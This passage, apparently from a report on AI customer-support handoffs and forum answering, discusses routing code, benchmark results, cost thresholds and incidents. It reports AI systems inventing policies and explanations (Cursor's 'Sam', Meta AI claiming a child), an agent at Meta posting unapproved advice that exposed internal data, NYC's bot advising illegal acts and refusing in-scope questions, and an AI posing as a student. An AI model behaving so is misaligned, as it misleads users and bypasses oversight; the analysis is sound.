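The support system that Wu and colleagues built gives code more control over handoffs than Intercom's does, because the model can only propose one. After each message, the software updates its counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person, using the model's proposed route, the action it selected and the current topic. The software then compares the counts with preset limits to decide whether to hand off the conversation.

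Suppose the shop adopts this design and sets both limits at two. A customer writes "agent". The model proposes a handoff, but the code has counted only one request, so the AI asks what is wrong. She replies that her kettle lid is cracked, and the AI asks for the order number. When she writes "just get me a person", the count reaches two and the code transfers her. The model can't override the limit, and an engineer who later disagrees with the decision can see which count triggered it.

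Code that counts a customer's requests for a person can miss some of them. Wu and colleagues' software resets the record when the topic changes, so that details of one problem don't affect another. If a customer asks for a person while discussing her kettle and then mentions a missing parcel, her first request may no longer count. The shop could avoid this by keeping a separate count for the whole conversation. Code also can't count a request that the model fails to recognize, such as "Is anyone actually there?"

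Wu and colleagues present their limits as settings, not as tested findings, and they didn't measure separately how often the handoffs were right. Their case for fixed code therefore depends on control and auditability. Those are good reasons to use it for payments and known dangers, where the facts are easy to check or a miss has serious consequences. Requests for a person and signs of frustration take too many forms for fixed code alone, so a learned router handles them better.

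### Needless and missed transfers in benchmarks

Testing a router requires defining what counts as a handoff. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for checking whether AI systems follow written policies, asks a model whether the conversation warranted a handoff and, separately, whether the AI's last reply made one. Fixed code then compares the two answers. Giving the customer a phone number or a help center link doesn't count as a handoff.

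*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed results. It tested 20 language models on 132 customer service cases, each with a written policy and a set of tools, including one that passes the case to a manager. Another language model played the customers, who had the same problem but behaved differently. The averages below are for the 14 models with the most complete and comparable records.

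The AI transferred customers needlessly much more often when they asked for an explanation. In 41 cases, it should have approved the request and closed the case. It passed 3.8% of these conversations to a manager when the customer had no special habits, but 31.2% when the customer wanted to know the reason for the outcome. Typically, the AI had already fixed the problem when the customer asked why it had occurred. The AI then said it couldn't see a cause and offered a manager.

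In one such case, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored the customer's service and then transferred her to a person anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the three that closed the case, but it gave her an explanation that its records didn't support. A low transfer rate can therefore result from an AI making up explanations.

Missed transfers were most common with customers who gave up easily. In 34 cases, the policy required the AI to refuse a request, take a callback number and notify a manager. The models completed 71.6% of these for the ordinary customer but only 47.7% for one who said "never mind" after the refusal. They made the right decision about equally often with both customers, but the second customer's conversation ended before they notified anyone. The shop could avoid this by having code open a ticket as soon as the AI records the refusal, using the phone number on file.

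The table compares some of the stronger models. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in each model's completion rate across all 132 cases, relative to its rate with the ordinary customer.

| Model | Completed when a transfer was required | Customer asks for the reason | Customer gives up early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.4% | −11.6 | −10.9 |
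| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | −12.4 | −12.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.2% | −15.9 | −12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.1% | −3.5 | −7.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.0% | −3.0 | −13.6 |

Each change is uncertain by about six points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The rates also probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary support, because Deng and colleagues kept the kinds of cases and customers that had affected results in a pilot run. Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that real callers often asked for a person, while participants in comparable laboratory conversations almost never did.

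### The dispute over "don't escalate" rules

Researchers and companies disagree about what an AI should do when a customer insists on a person. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study unrelated to the support system above, describes an airline case in which the AI correctly refuses to refund a completed flight. The customer asks whether the AI is calling him a liar and demands a supervisor, and the AI transfers him. The researchers call the transfer a surrender, but under Intercom's default settings it would be the right response to a clear request. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also counts a transfer as a failure if the AI could have completed or refused the request itself.

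Some operators write the stricter view into their instructions with a "don't escalate" rule, which tells the AI to keep conversations it would otherwise hand off. This can trap a customer with an AI that can't help. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) tested models on simulated banking support, and the best one completed only about a quarter of the tasks. A rule that kept customers with that AI would have left most such requests unsolved. Newer models may do better.

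Such rules do address a real waste of staff time. Intercom reports that most customers accept an offered handoff even when Fin could have solved the problem. Holding firm can also improve results. In *XYEval*, customers pushed a plausible but wrong solution and wouldn't drop it until the AI explained why it was wrong. This cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on airline tasks by 53.3%, but by only 15.6% when it was instructed to expect insistence and defend its reasoning. However, the score measured completed tasks, not transfers.

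Intercom announced in *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (February 2026) that Fin now follows these rules more reliably, but gave no figures. The change applied automatically to existing rules, so a rule that Fin used to ignore could start keeping customers from reaching a person, even though nobody at the business had changed it. Intercom's current instructions still warn that Fin may not obey such a rule when a customer clearly asks for a person. That protects some customers, but neither they nor the business can be sure what Fin will do. Intercom also bills for resolutions, which gives it a financial interest in keeping conversations with Fin.

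Whether a rule saves money depends on how many customers give up. Suppose 400 of the shop's customers ask for a person in their first message each day, and a new rule has the AI try to help once before it transfers them. If the AI solves 40% of their problems, the shop avoids 160 handoffs and saves $800. The other 240 have to ask again. If losing a customer this way costs $50, the saving is gone once 16 of them, or about 7%, give up. (These figures are invented.)

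The shop could easily miss this loss, because a customer who gives up lowers the number of handoffs just as much as one the AI has helped. The rule can also cause the anger that another rule is meant to detect. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues give an example of a caller who became frustrated because the system failed to transfer him to a person.

Letting the AI try once to help before a transfer is therefore much easier to defend than blocking transfers, provided the AI has something new to try and always transfers a customer who asks again. The AI should skip even that attempt in cases of danger, fraud or distress, and when the law obliges the shop to honor a request for a person.

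## When many people read one answer

In the examples so far, each wrong answer has misled one customer. On the shop's forum, anyone can read the AI's replies. A customer asks which descaler is safe for her coffee machine, and the AI names one that damages the seals. Other owners of the machine find the thread and use the same descaler.

Let N be the number of other readers, and a the share of them who act on the answer before someone corrects it. If each reader who acts on it loses as much as the asker, an error that causes a loss of c in a private chat causes a total loss of c(1 + aN) on the forum. The 1 is for the asker, since we assume the asker acts on the answer.

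Readers also lose something when the AI doesn't answer. The asker has to wait for staff, and so do other customers with the same problem. Let d be the cost of waiting for each person, and r the share of readers who need the answer in the meantime. With h as the handoff cost, deferring costs h + d(1 + rN), and the AI should answer whenever

p > 1 − [h + d(1 + rN)] / [c(1 + aN)].

In the shop, h is $5 and c is $50. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 other people read each forum answer and that a and r are both 5%. Ten readers then act on a wrong answer along with the asker, so it costs $550. If waiting costs nothing, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 1 − 5/550 = 0.991. If waiting costs each person $0.50, deferring costs $10.50 and the threshold is 0.981.

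Under the 0.981 rule, the AI answers only the questions in the 99.5% band, so coverage falls from 80% to 30%. If all 10,000 daily questions came through the forum, this rule would cost the shop $81,750 a day. Keeping the private cutoff of 0.90 would cost $175,000 a day, because the AI would make 265 more errors at $550 each.

### Why the threshold stays below certainty

The table shows how the threshold and coverage change with readership, first without waiting costs and then with them.

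| Other readers | Cost of an error | Threshold, no waiting cost | Coverage | Threshold, $0.50 waiting cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 0.900 | 80% | 0.890 | 80% |
| 10 | $75 | 0.933 | 60% | 0.923 | 60% |
| 50 | $175 | 0.971 | 30% | 0.961 | 60% |
| 200 | $550 | 0.991 | 30% | 0.981 | 30% |
| 1,000 | $2,550 | 0.998 | 0% | 0.988 | 30% |
| 10,000 | $25,050 | 0.9998 | 0% | 0.990 | 30% |

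If we ignore the harm from waiting, the threshold keeps rising toward 1 as more people read the answer. Above 380 readers, the AI shouldn't answer even the questions it gets right 99.5% of the time. Once we include that harm, the threshold levels off at 0.99, and the AI can answer those questions however many people read the thread.

The difference arises because a larger readership means more people waiting as well as more people who might be misled. The shop pays a staff member $5 only once per question, so with many readers the choice depends mostly on the cost to each reader. Acting on an answer from the 99.5% band costs a reader $0.25 on average, and waiting for staff costs $0.50.

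As N grows, the threshold approaches 1 − (d × r)/(c × a), so its limit depends on the kind of question. If waiting during an outage cost each person $5, the threshold with 200 readers would be 0.891, and the AI should answer the top three bands, as it does in private. A question about which descaler to buy is less urgent. If only 1% of readers needed the answer before staff could reply, the limit would be 0.998, and with more than 700 readers the AI should leave even the 99.5% band to staff.

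Readership also varies between threads. Suppose 90% of the forum's threads get 20 readers each and the other 10% get 1,820, so the average is still 200. A single threshold based on that average gives 30% coverage. If the shop can tell the two kinds apart, perhaps because the busy threads rank high in search engines, it can raise coverage to 57% by using a threshold of 0.94 for the quiet threads and 0.989 for the busy ones.

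### How far corrections reach

The share of readers who act on an error depends partly on how quickly someone corrects it. Suppose one reader in ten would act on an uncorrected wrong answer, and would do so immediately after reading it. The 5% in the example then means that the correction appears after half the readers have read the answer. If it appeared after only a fifth had read it, a would be 2%, the threshold would fall to 0.958, and coverage would double to 60%. If it appeared after nine-tenths had read it, the threshold would rise to 0.989.

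Most of the evidence on corrections comes from social media, where readers often object quickly. On X, contributors to the Community Notes program write corrections, and X displays a note under a post only if enough other contributors rate it helpful. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined posts that eventually received a displayed note. Within two hours of being posted, 99.3% had at least one fact-checking comment.

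But such comments also appeared within two hours on 79% of a sample of posts for which nobody had written or requested a note, so an objection in the replies is weak evidence that a post is wrong. Those posts also averaged about 950 comments each. A support thread with a handful of replies has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Formal corrections take much longer. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone writes the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. Nearly 88% of the notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. ISD, a research institute that studies online disinformation, found that helpful notes took a median of more than 15 hours to appear, although most views come in the first few hours. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims in its sample received a visible note,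 and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

Many errors never get a displayed correction. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok judged false, 7.0% carried a displayed note by October. Popular posts were somewhat more likely to have one, so weighting by likes raises the figure to 11.1%. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but a second AI system agreed with about 80% of those it could check.

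Getting people to write more corrections may not help much. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) found that users of the Chinese platform Weibo wrote more corrections after it began paying for them, but the number displayed showed no clear additional rise over the full period after the policy began. Each displayed correction also drew less engagement than expected.

The shop's forum should do better than this, because the shop owns it. Staff can edit or delete a wrong answer without waiting for strangers to vote, and can message everyone who replied in the thread. They usually can't reach people who read the answer, acted on it and never came back, so a correction under the original post will protect later readers much better than earlier ones.

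Readers may also doubt answers that are right. When Grok gave a true or false verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, but X's rules don't allow it to display them. A forum that lets staff mark an AI answer as checked would save some readers an unnecessary wait and prevent a confident but mistaken reply from overriding a correct answer.

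### One public error or many private ones

The same wrong answer given in many private chats can cost more than one public error. Suppose a help article contains a false sentence about warranties, and the AI repeats it to 20 customers a day. If each wrong answer costs the shop $50, the total is $1,000 a day, or $30,000 if nobody notices for a month. Even one day's total is more than the $550 cost of one forum error with 200 readers.

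Readers are also more likely to catch the forum error. If each of the 200 readers had a 1% chance of knowing the right answer and posting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. Customers in private chats asked because they didn't know the answer, and they see only the replies sent to them.

Private errors can be easier to correct once someone finds them. If the shop has kept its transcripts and a way to contact the customers, it can write to everyone who received the false warranty terms, which it can't do for people who read a forum without posting.

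The threshold stays at 0.90 if staff have to handle each private question separately, because repetition multiplies the cost of wrong answers and the cost of handoffs equally. The calculation changes if one check by a person covers every later use of the answer. With 600 uses a month, even an answer that is 99.5% likely to be right has an expected monthly loss of $150, so a $5 check is well worth it. The shop should therefore have staff check its most common answers in advance, even if the AI is confident about them.

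### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI responder. The email stated, according to eWeek, that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

The customer could not easily discover either fact from the email, and the false explanation matched his experience, since he really had been logged out. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* includes a New York Times report that the bot told several customers about the supposed change, so the error was repeated in separate private exchanges.

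The answer became public when a user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites popular with programmers. Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the news spread quickly and users reported canceling their subscriptions. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that the answer was wrong and that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. eWeek reports that Cursor afterward labeled its AI replies.

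Publicity helped correct the error, but it also increased the harm. People who had never written to support read the false policy, and some also learned that Cursor used an unlabeled bot to answer support requests. An estimate of the harm from a private error should therefore include the small chance that it spreads this way.

For most answers that chance is too small to change the rule. Suppose one in 100,000 of the shop's wrong answers caused a public scandal. At 280 errors a day, that would be about one scandal a year. If each cost $1 million, scandals would add $10 to the average cost of an error and raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.917. The AI should still answer the same three bands. Statements about the shop's own policies may need a stricter rule, since they apply to every customer and are more likely to spread. Requiring a matching help article before the AI states a policy would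 be a simple safeguard against invented policies like Sam's.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in fall 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), first published in March 2024, describes answers that would have led owners to act illegally, including that they could take workers' tips and refuse cash. When ten Markup staff members separately asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, the bot told all ten that they didn't, though the law requires it with minor exceptions.

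The bot gave ten wrong answers out of ten, so it was probably misleading at least about three-quarters of the people who asked that question at the time. But it had once given a Markup reporter the correct answer. A city employee who tested the question a single time could have seen that answer and concluded that the bot was reliable. Checking an answer in advance protects people who ask later only if the bot reuses the checked text, or if testers repeat the question often enough to see how much the answers vary.

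The bot had been online for about five months when the investigation appeared, and nobody could tell how many owners had followed its advice. A private channel has the advantage that its operator can trace the people who received a wrong answer. The city gave up much of that advantage because its policy was to delete most chat data within 30 days.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it. The City (2024), a local newsroom that worked with The Markup, reported that the website soon carried a warning not to use the bot's answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

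Officials also appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer, which created the opposite problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the bot refusing questions about trash collection and business licenses, subjects it should have covered. In the technology office's own review, the bot gave no answer to 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered. The auditors asked one question about trash disposal twice and got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second.

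The audit also shows that user ratings in a private channel reveal little about how often its answers are wrong. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The office divided the negative ratings by all questions and reported about 2% negative feedback, in effect counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors emphasized that 71% of raters were dissatisfied. That figure probably overstates the problem, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither percentage measures accuracy, since a user who believes a wrong answer may rate it highly.

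The office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated that dividing by all questions asked would give weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August. At those rates, about 160 to 330 of the 2,200 questions would not have received an accurate answer. Even if every negative rating was for one of these failures, most of the failures would not have shown up in the feedback.

A change of government and a budget gap led the city to shut the bot down. A member of the new mayor's transition team had read the news reports and suggested that cutting the bot could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, 22 months after the first investigation.

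### The Meta forum incident

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted bad advice on an internal forum. An employee had posted a technical question, and a software engineer used the in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see it. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal communications and an incident report.

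The advice was wrong, and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the employee who had asked the question followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see internal data about employees and users they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

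Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton responded that the agent had only answered a question and that a person could also have given bad advice. Clayton added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the incident would not have happened if the employee had known better or checked further.

The cost rule can account for human error. If the shop's staff were wrong on 4% of forum questions, each of their mistakes would also cost $550, adding $22 to the average cost of a handoff. The threshold would fall from 0.981 to 0.941, and the AI should then answer questions in the 96.5% band as well.

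Meta's reply shows only that both the agent and a person can be wrong. To support its defense, Meta would need to compare the agent's error rate with that of the engineers who usually answer such questions. The Verge points out that a person might have tested the advice or thought harder before sharing it.

The label is a weaker defense. A footer identified the post as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this, but they followed the advice anyway. One case can't show how often labels make readers more careful, but it does show that an organization shouldn't assume a low value of a just because it labels its AI's answers.

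Meta has a stronger point about the missing checks. Only one reader had to act for the harm to occur, so the damage a single error could do mattered more here than the number of readers. Privacy Guides notes that an employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the severity. If a second person had to approve any change that opened access to sensitive data, bad advice would do less damage whether it came from an AI or a colleague.

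But the comparison with a human adviser leaves out how the advice reached the forum. The engineer had asked for an analysis and could have tested, corrected or discarded it. The agent instead posted it directly, skipping the only review it would have had before others could act on it.

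## Staying silent, drafting and delaying in shared channels

The agent at Meta could have posted nothing, and someone else on the forum might have given a better answer. An AI responder can stay silent in a shared channel because other people can see the question, but doing so in a private chat would mean abandoning the customer.

Suppose the AI on the shop's forum waits an hour before deferring a question, to give other customers a chance to reply. As before, ten of the 200 other readers need the answer too, so deferring costs $10.50. If the extra hour costs the asker and those ten readers $0.10 each, waiting costs $1.10 in all. (These figures are invented.) A correct reply from a customer saves the shop the $10.50, so waiting is worthwhile if more than about one question in ten gets a correct reply within the hour.

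Customers make mistakes too. If 1% of their replies are wrong, waiting is worthwhile only if more than 22% of questions get a reply. If more than 1.9% are wrong, waiting isn't worthwhile at any reply rate unless someone corrects the errors quickly. Customers therefore have to be about as accurate as the AI would need to be to answer on the forum itself.

The AI also shouldn't wait when it is confident enough. If 60% of questions got a correct reply within the hour, waiting would cost an average of $5.30 per question, compared with $2.75 for an immediate answer from the 99.5% band.

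### Ways to hold back

Complete silence is only one way to keep the AI from answering too much in public.

| Rule | What the AI does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speak only when addressed | Answers if someone names it or replies to it | Newcomers don't know they have to call it |
| Wait, then answer | Answers if nobody else has after a set time | The asker may not want an AI's answer |
| Draft for staff | Posts nothing until a person approves the draft | The draft sits unread |
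| Reply privately | Sends the answer to the asker alone | Nobody else can correct it or learn from it |
| Post with a label | Answers in public, marked as an AI | Readers may act on the answer anyway |
| Keep to its own channel | Answers only where people have come to ask it | Askers have to guess which channel to use |

A private reply cuts the cost of an error from $550 to $50, so the AI can answer many more questions. But the ten other readers still have no answer, and customers may keep working on a problem the asker considers solved. A label leaves readers to decide whether to follow the answer, and the employee at Meta followed the bad advice even though it was labeled. Drafts work as they do in triage, except that on a forum a customer may answer while the draft waits for approval.

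### Rules for group chats

An AI in a group chat may receive every message, most of which aren't meant for it. Developers often write instructions for when it should reply. One example is OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default instructions for a program that runs personal AI agents. Under the template, the agent should reply when someone addresses it or when it can add clear value or correct important misinformation. It should stay silent when people are chatting casually or when "someone already answered".

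An earlier version of the template gave a reason: "Humans in group chats do not respond to every single message." It also had the agent return a fixed code whenever it chose not to speak. An operator who logs those codes can meet Shahid and colleagues' requirement that records distinguish deliberate silence from a crash.

*Quiet Mode*, a rule file from another agent toolkit, is stricter. In a group, the agent may speak only if someone mentions it, replies to it or uses one of its commands. It may answer normally in direct messages, and it must not answer a question addressed to another bot.

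Ordinary code can check whether a message mentions the AI, but the model has to judge whether a reply would add "clear value", and models often overrate their own answers. The stricter rule, replying only when mentioned, can miss urgent messages, since a customer who writes "my heater is smoking, is that normal?" may not mention the bot. The shop's AI could still alert staff without replying in the chat.

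General instructions to hold back may not make an agent do so. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Two had instructions to stay out of a discussion when unsure. One took part in 11 communities and the other in four, compared with eight for the default agent.

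The experiment can't show whether the cautious agents spoke less often, because Wilson and colleagues compared the length, style and topics of messages, not their number. A shared task file also required every agent to comment on posts in each session. An operator who adds "when in doubt, stay silent" to one file should check that another file doesn't require the AI to post.

### Meta AI in Facebook groups

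In 2024, Meta AI began answering questions in some Facebook groups. According to a Meta help page quoted in The Conversation's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, the assistant would reply if someone tagged it, or if someone asked a question and "no one responds within an hour". Group administrators could turn it off.

A parent in a New York City group with tens of thousands of members asked about experiences with school programs for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta AI replied that it had such a child, who attended a specific public school. This was the top-ranked comment on the post, according to 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*. In a Boston-area group for swapping unwanted items, Meta AI offered a camera and an air conditioner that didn't exist, exactly one hour after a member asked for certain items. Fortune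 (2024) mentioned both incidents in an article that also gave tips for avoiding the assistant.

An hour without a reply doesn't mean the asker wants an AI's answer. Both posts asked for something only people could supply, so a longer wait wouldn't have helped. Posts therefore need triage before a timer is applied. On the shop's forum, the AI could answer "How do I descale this machine?" after an hour, but it should never answer "Has anyone had this machine for more than two years?"

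Public answers also create work for whoever runs the group. Symonds (2025), in *Turn off Facebook Group AI*, complains that an assistant called "Damien Fix" kept posting inaccurate answers in his group, Ask Damien. He had to delete them and reject new threads it tried to start until he found the setting that turned it off. The assistant's name could easily have led readers to think he had approved its answers, though this is only one owner's account.

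Platforms may object to automatic replies as well. CommsLayer, which sells support software, has stopped its AI from answering public comments on Facebook and Instagram (*AI agent disabled on FB and IG comments*). Meta had flagged a merchant's account for "automations that mimic human activity", even though the tool replied to fewer than 40% of comments, after random delays of up to 20 minutes. CommsLayer couldn't prove that its tool was the cause, but it now recommends having the AI draft replies for the merchant's team instead.

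### Jill Watson at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech tested selective answering on a course forum in 2016. About 300 students in an online artificial intelligence course posted roughly 10,000 messages a term, too many for the professor, Ashok Goel, and his eight teaching assistants. According to Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant*, students tended to ask the same questions every term. Goel's team therefore used about 40,000 past postings to build a ninth assistant, named Jill Watson.

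*Jill Watson* (Goel and Polepeddi, 2018) describes software that sorted each new question into a category and retrieved an answer from an earlier term. If its confidence in the category was above 97%, it returned the answer. Otherwise, it left the question to the human assistants. It checked the forum every 15 minutes between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m. and answered only if no human assistant had done so.

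From January, the system posted its answers in a forum that students couldn't see, which let the team test it on real questions without the risk that a student would act on a wrong answer. Many of the answers were odd or irrelevant. When a student wanted to organize a meet-up to go over the video lessons, for example, the system suggested a textbook to supplement them. As the answers improved, human assistants checked them and posted the correct ones. By the end of March, the system was posting directly.

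The 97% threshold applied to the software's confidence that it had sorted the question correctly, not to how often its answers were right. Goel and Polepeddi report that the first version answered only a small share of questions, and that almost all of its answers were correct or nearly correct. A rebuilt version in spring 2017 answered 34% of the questions about the course's three assignments, and 91% of its answers were correct. At those rates, it would get about three of every 100 such questions wrong and leave 66 to people.

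That selective risk of 9% would be far too high for the shop's forum. But a wrong answer about an essay's word limit probably does less harm than one that ruins a coffee machine, and human assistants read the forum where it would appear. The researchers thought it was too early to judge whether the system had reduced the staff's work answering questions.

The team didn't tell students that Jill Watson was an AI until April 26, although one student had voiced his suspicion in February. Georgia Tech describes the students' response as uniformly positive. Before the announcement, though, they had no reason to check its answers more carefully than a person's.

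The system's successor uses OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Goel's *The Return of Jill Watson* (2024), it answers from the syllabus, textbooks, video transcripts and slides, and can hold a longer conversation. It declines to answer if these materials don't contain enough information, and it checks each answer against its source before sending it. *Generalizing a Highly Configurable Analytics Pipeline to Replicate and Support Educational Research* (2026), which uses data from the 2023–24 academic year, still describes it as answering in the class forum.

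In tests on synthetic questions, the new version correctly answered about 75% to 80% of those drawn from syllabi and usually more than 90% of those drawn from textbooks. So it did worst on routine course information, the kind the first Jill Watson handled. In fall 2023, the team gave access to a randomly chosen part of a class of more than 600 students. About 66% of the students with access earned an A, compared with 62% of the rest. Goel calls the differences in grades intriguing but small enough to warrant caution.

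### Drafts that only the instructor sees

At the University of Auckland, an AI called AIDA drafted forum answers but couldn't publish them. Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025) argue in *Oversight in Action* that a forum suits this arrangement because students don't expect an immediate reply, so the wait for review is only a minor inconvenience.

The instructor starts by typing a command under a student's question. The software hides these commands from students. One command searches the course materials and old forum posts for relevant passages. Another has OpenAI's GPT-4 write a draft using any passages and extra instructions the instructor has chosen. The instructor then either edits and publishes the draft or deletes it.

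Qiao and colleagues tried AIDA in the first six weeks of a 12-week programming course with 307 students. The instructor used it to answer 95 of the 253 posts in the study. More than half of its drafts for these posts needed fewer than ten edits, mostly to delete unnecessary material.

In an interview, the instructor reported that AIDA saved time on general programming questions and on questions answered in the assignment handouts. It was less useful when the answer depended on very specific context, because finding the right passages took too long. Writing short replies by hand was sometimes quicker.

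Because the instructor requests each draft, there is less waste than when staff receive a draft for every message and discard most of them. But the instructor still has to read every question, and a question nobody opens gets no draft.

The evidence comes from one course and one instructor. The study had no comparison period without AIDA and didn't measure the time saved. The instructor also chose which questions to use AIDA for, so the edit counts don't show how good its drafts would have been on the other 158 posts.

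AIDA could also post as an anonymous student, and about three-quarters of the drafting commands used this feature. The aim was to encourage students to help one another. Students had been told that the forum included an AI, but they couldn't identify its posts, and some replied with follow-up questions as if to a classmate. The instructor then had to keep answering under the same false identity. On the shop's forum, this would mean presenting the company's advice as a customer's experience.

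Better models weaken the case for approving every draft. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) compared models with educators on 170 real questions, using an expert's answers as the standard. Models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the educators' original answers, which they had often written under time pressure. The researchers still recommend that teachers approve answers, because models can invent facts or miss the context of a course. An AI judge did the scoring. In a calibration test, it matched an expert's score exactly only 55% of the time, though it was usually within one point on a 0-to-5 scale.

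Whether review is worthwhile depends, as in triage, on how many of the remaining errors a teacher would catch and how much those errors matter, so a higher average score isn't enough to decide it.

### A separate channel for the AI

VRChat, a social platform for virtual reality, has two support channels on the chat service Discord, one where members can ask other people and one where they can ask a bot called Kapa.ai. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both channels from August 2023 to June 2024.

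| | Peer channel | AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Opening questions | 8,482 | 2,905 |
| All replies | 73,302 | 25,356 |
| Replies from the bot | – | 19,920 |
| Replies from people, per question | 8.6 | 1.9 |

People wrote more than four times as many replies per question in the peer channel as in the bot's channel, counting follow-ups from the askers. Both channels had almost nine replies per question in total, but the bot wrote most of those in its own channel, where it splits each answer into three messages.

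Questions to the bot were usually short, such as "How do I create avatars?" In the peer channel, people more often described what they had already tried and attached screenshots, which the bot couldn't usefully read. Other members almost never reacted to the bot's answers.

Members of the peer channel could together solve problems that no single person could. They replied "same problem here" to one another's posts, which solved nothing immediately but showed that a fault was widespread. In one such thread, members largely solved the problem after about six months and more than 650 replies. A bot that answered each member separately would have made this pattern harder to see.

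Some people asked in both channels. One user asked other members about correcting the age on an account, got no reply, and then tried the bot. Another got code from the bot that VRChat didn't seem to support, so they asked people instead and explained what had gone wrong. These users in effect handed off their own questions, but only because they knew about both channels and were willing to ask twice.

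Zhang and colleagues propose that the bot post unresolved questions in the peer channel for the asker, with the asker's permission, and label the posts as AI-written. The bot would never answer questions in that channel.

The study doesn't show which channel gave better help. It didn't measure how many problems either one solved, and people chose where to ask, so the bot may have received easier questions. The data are also more than two years old. Still, the results suggest that a separate channel can give people quick answers without the bot interrupting discussions among members.

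### Whether silence keeps a forum alive

If an AI answers too many questions, people may have little reason to use the forum. Qiao and colleagues cite a study of an assistant at the University of California, Berkeley, that helped students with programming assignments outside the course forum. Forum posts fell notably, and instructors saw less of what students were struggling with.

*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) argues that an AI company can gain by leaving some questions to a forum. The paper's mathematical model begins with a new topic on which the AI has no data. In each round, users choose between the AI and the forum, with more choosing whichever serves them better. If the AI doesn't answer a user's question, the user posts it on the forum. The resulting discussions become training data and make the AI more accurate in later rounds.

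In the paper's example, the forum always gives users a benefit of 0.5, and the AI's accuracy is 1 − e^(−0.3D), where D is the amount of forum data so far. A round in which everyone uses the forum adds 1 to D. If the AI answers from the start, it draws users away from the forum and is 59% accurate by round five. If it stays silent for four rounds, D reaches 4 and the AI is 70% accurate in round five. Over ten rounds, the silent start raises the company's revenue by about 5% and users' total benefit by about 8%.

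Silence doesn't always help both the company and its users. Under other settings of the same model, it can raise revenue but leave users worse off, or the reverse. The model also includes only one AI. As Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge, users whom one AI turned away could go to a competitor instead of the forum, so each company might refuse to stay silent even if all would benefit from better data. The model also assumes that everyone without an answer posts on the forum, but real customers may give up.

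Their definition of selective response also includes deliberately giving worse answers and falsely claiming to lack data. The shop doesn't need to mislead anyone, since its AI can suggest that other owners may know more and link to the forum.

The argument applies best to knowledge that customers have and the shop lacks, such as how well a new coffee machine works with very hard water. For most other questions, deferring to staff also produces an answer the AI can use later, and the customer doesn't have to hope that someone replies.

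### Questions that nobody answers

Some questions never get a reply, so an AI that leaves them to the community leaves them unanswered. In September 2023, a VRChat user posted a long, careful description of a controller fault and asked whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had responded by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper.

Suppose the shop's forum gets 300 questions a day. Customers answer 60% within an hour, and the AI then answers 30% of the rest, which leaves 84 unanswered. A staff member who sees one of these may assume that the AI is handling it, while the AI has stayed silent on the assumption that staff will. Customers may also hold back because they expect an official reply.

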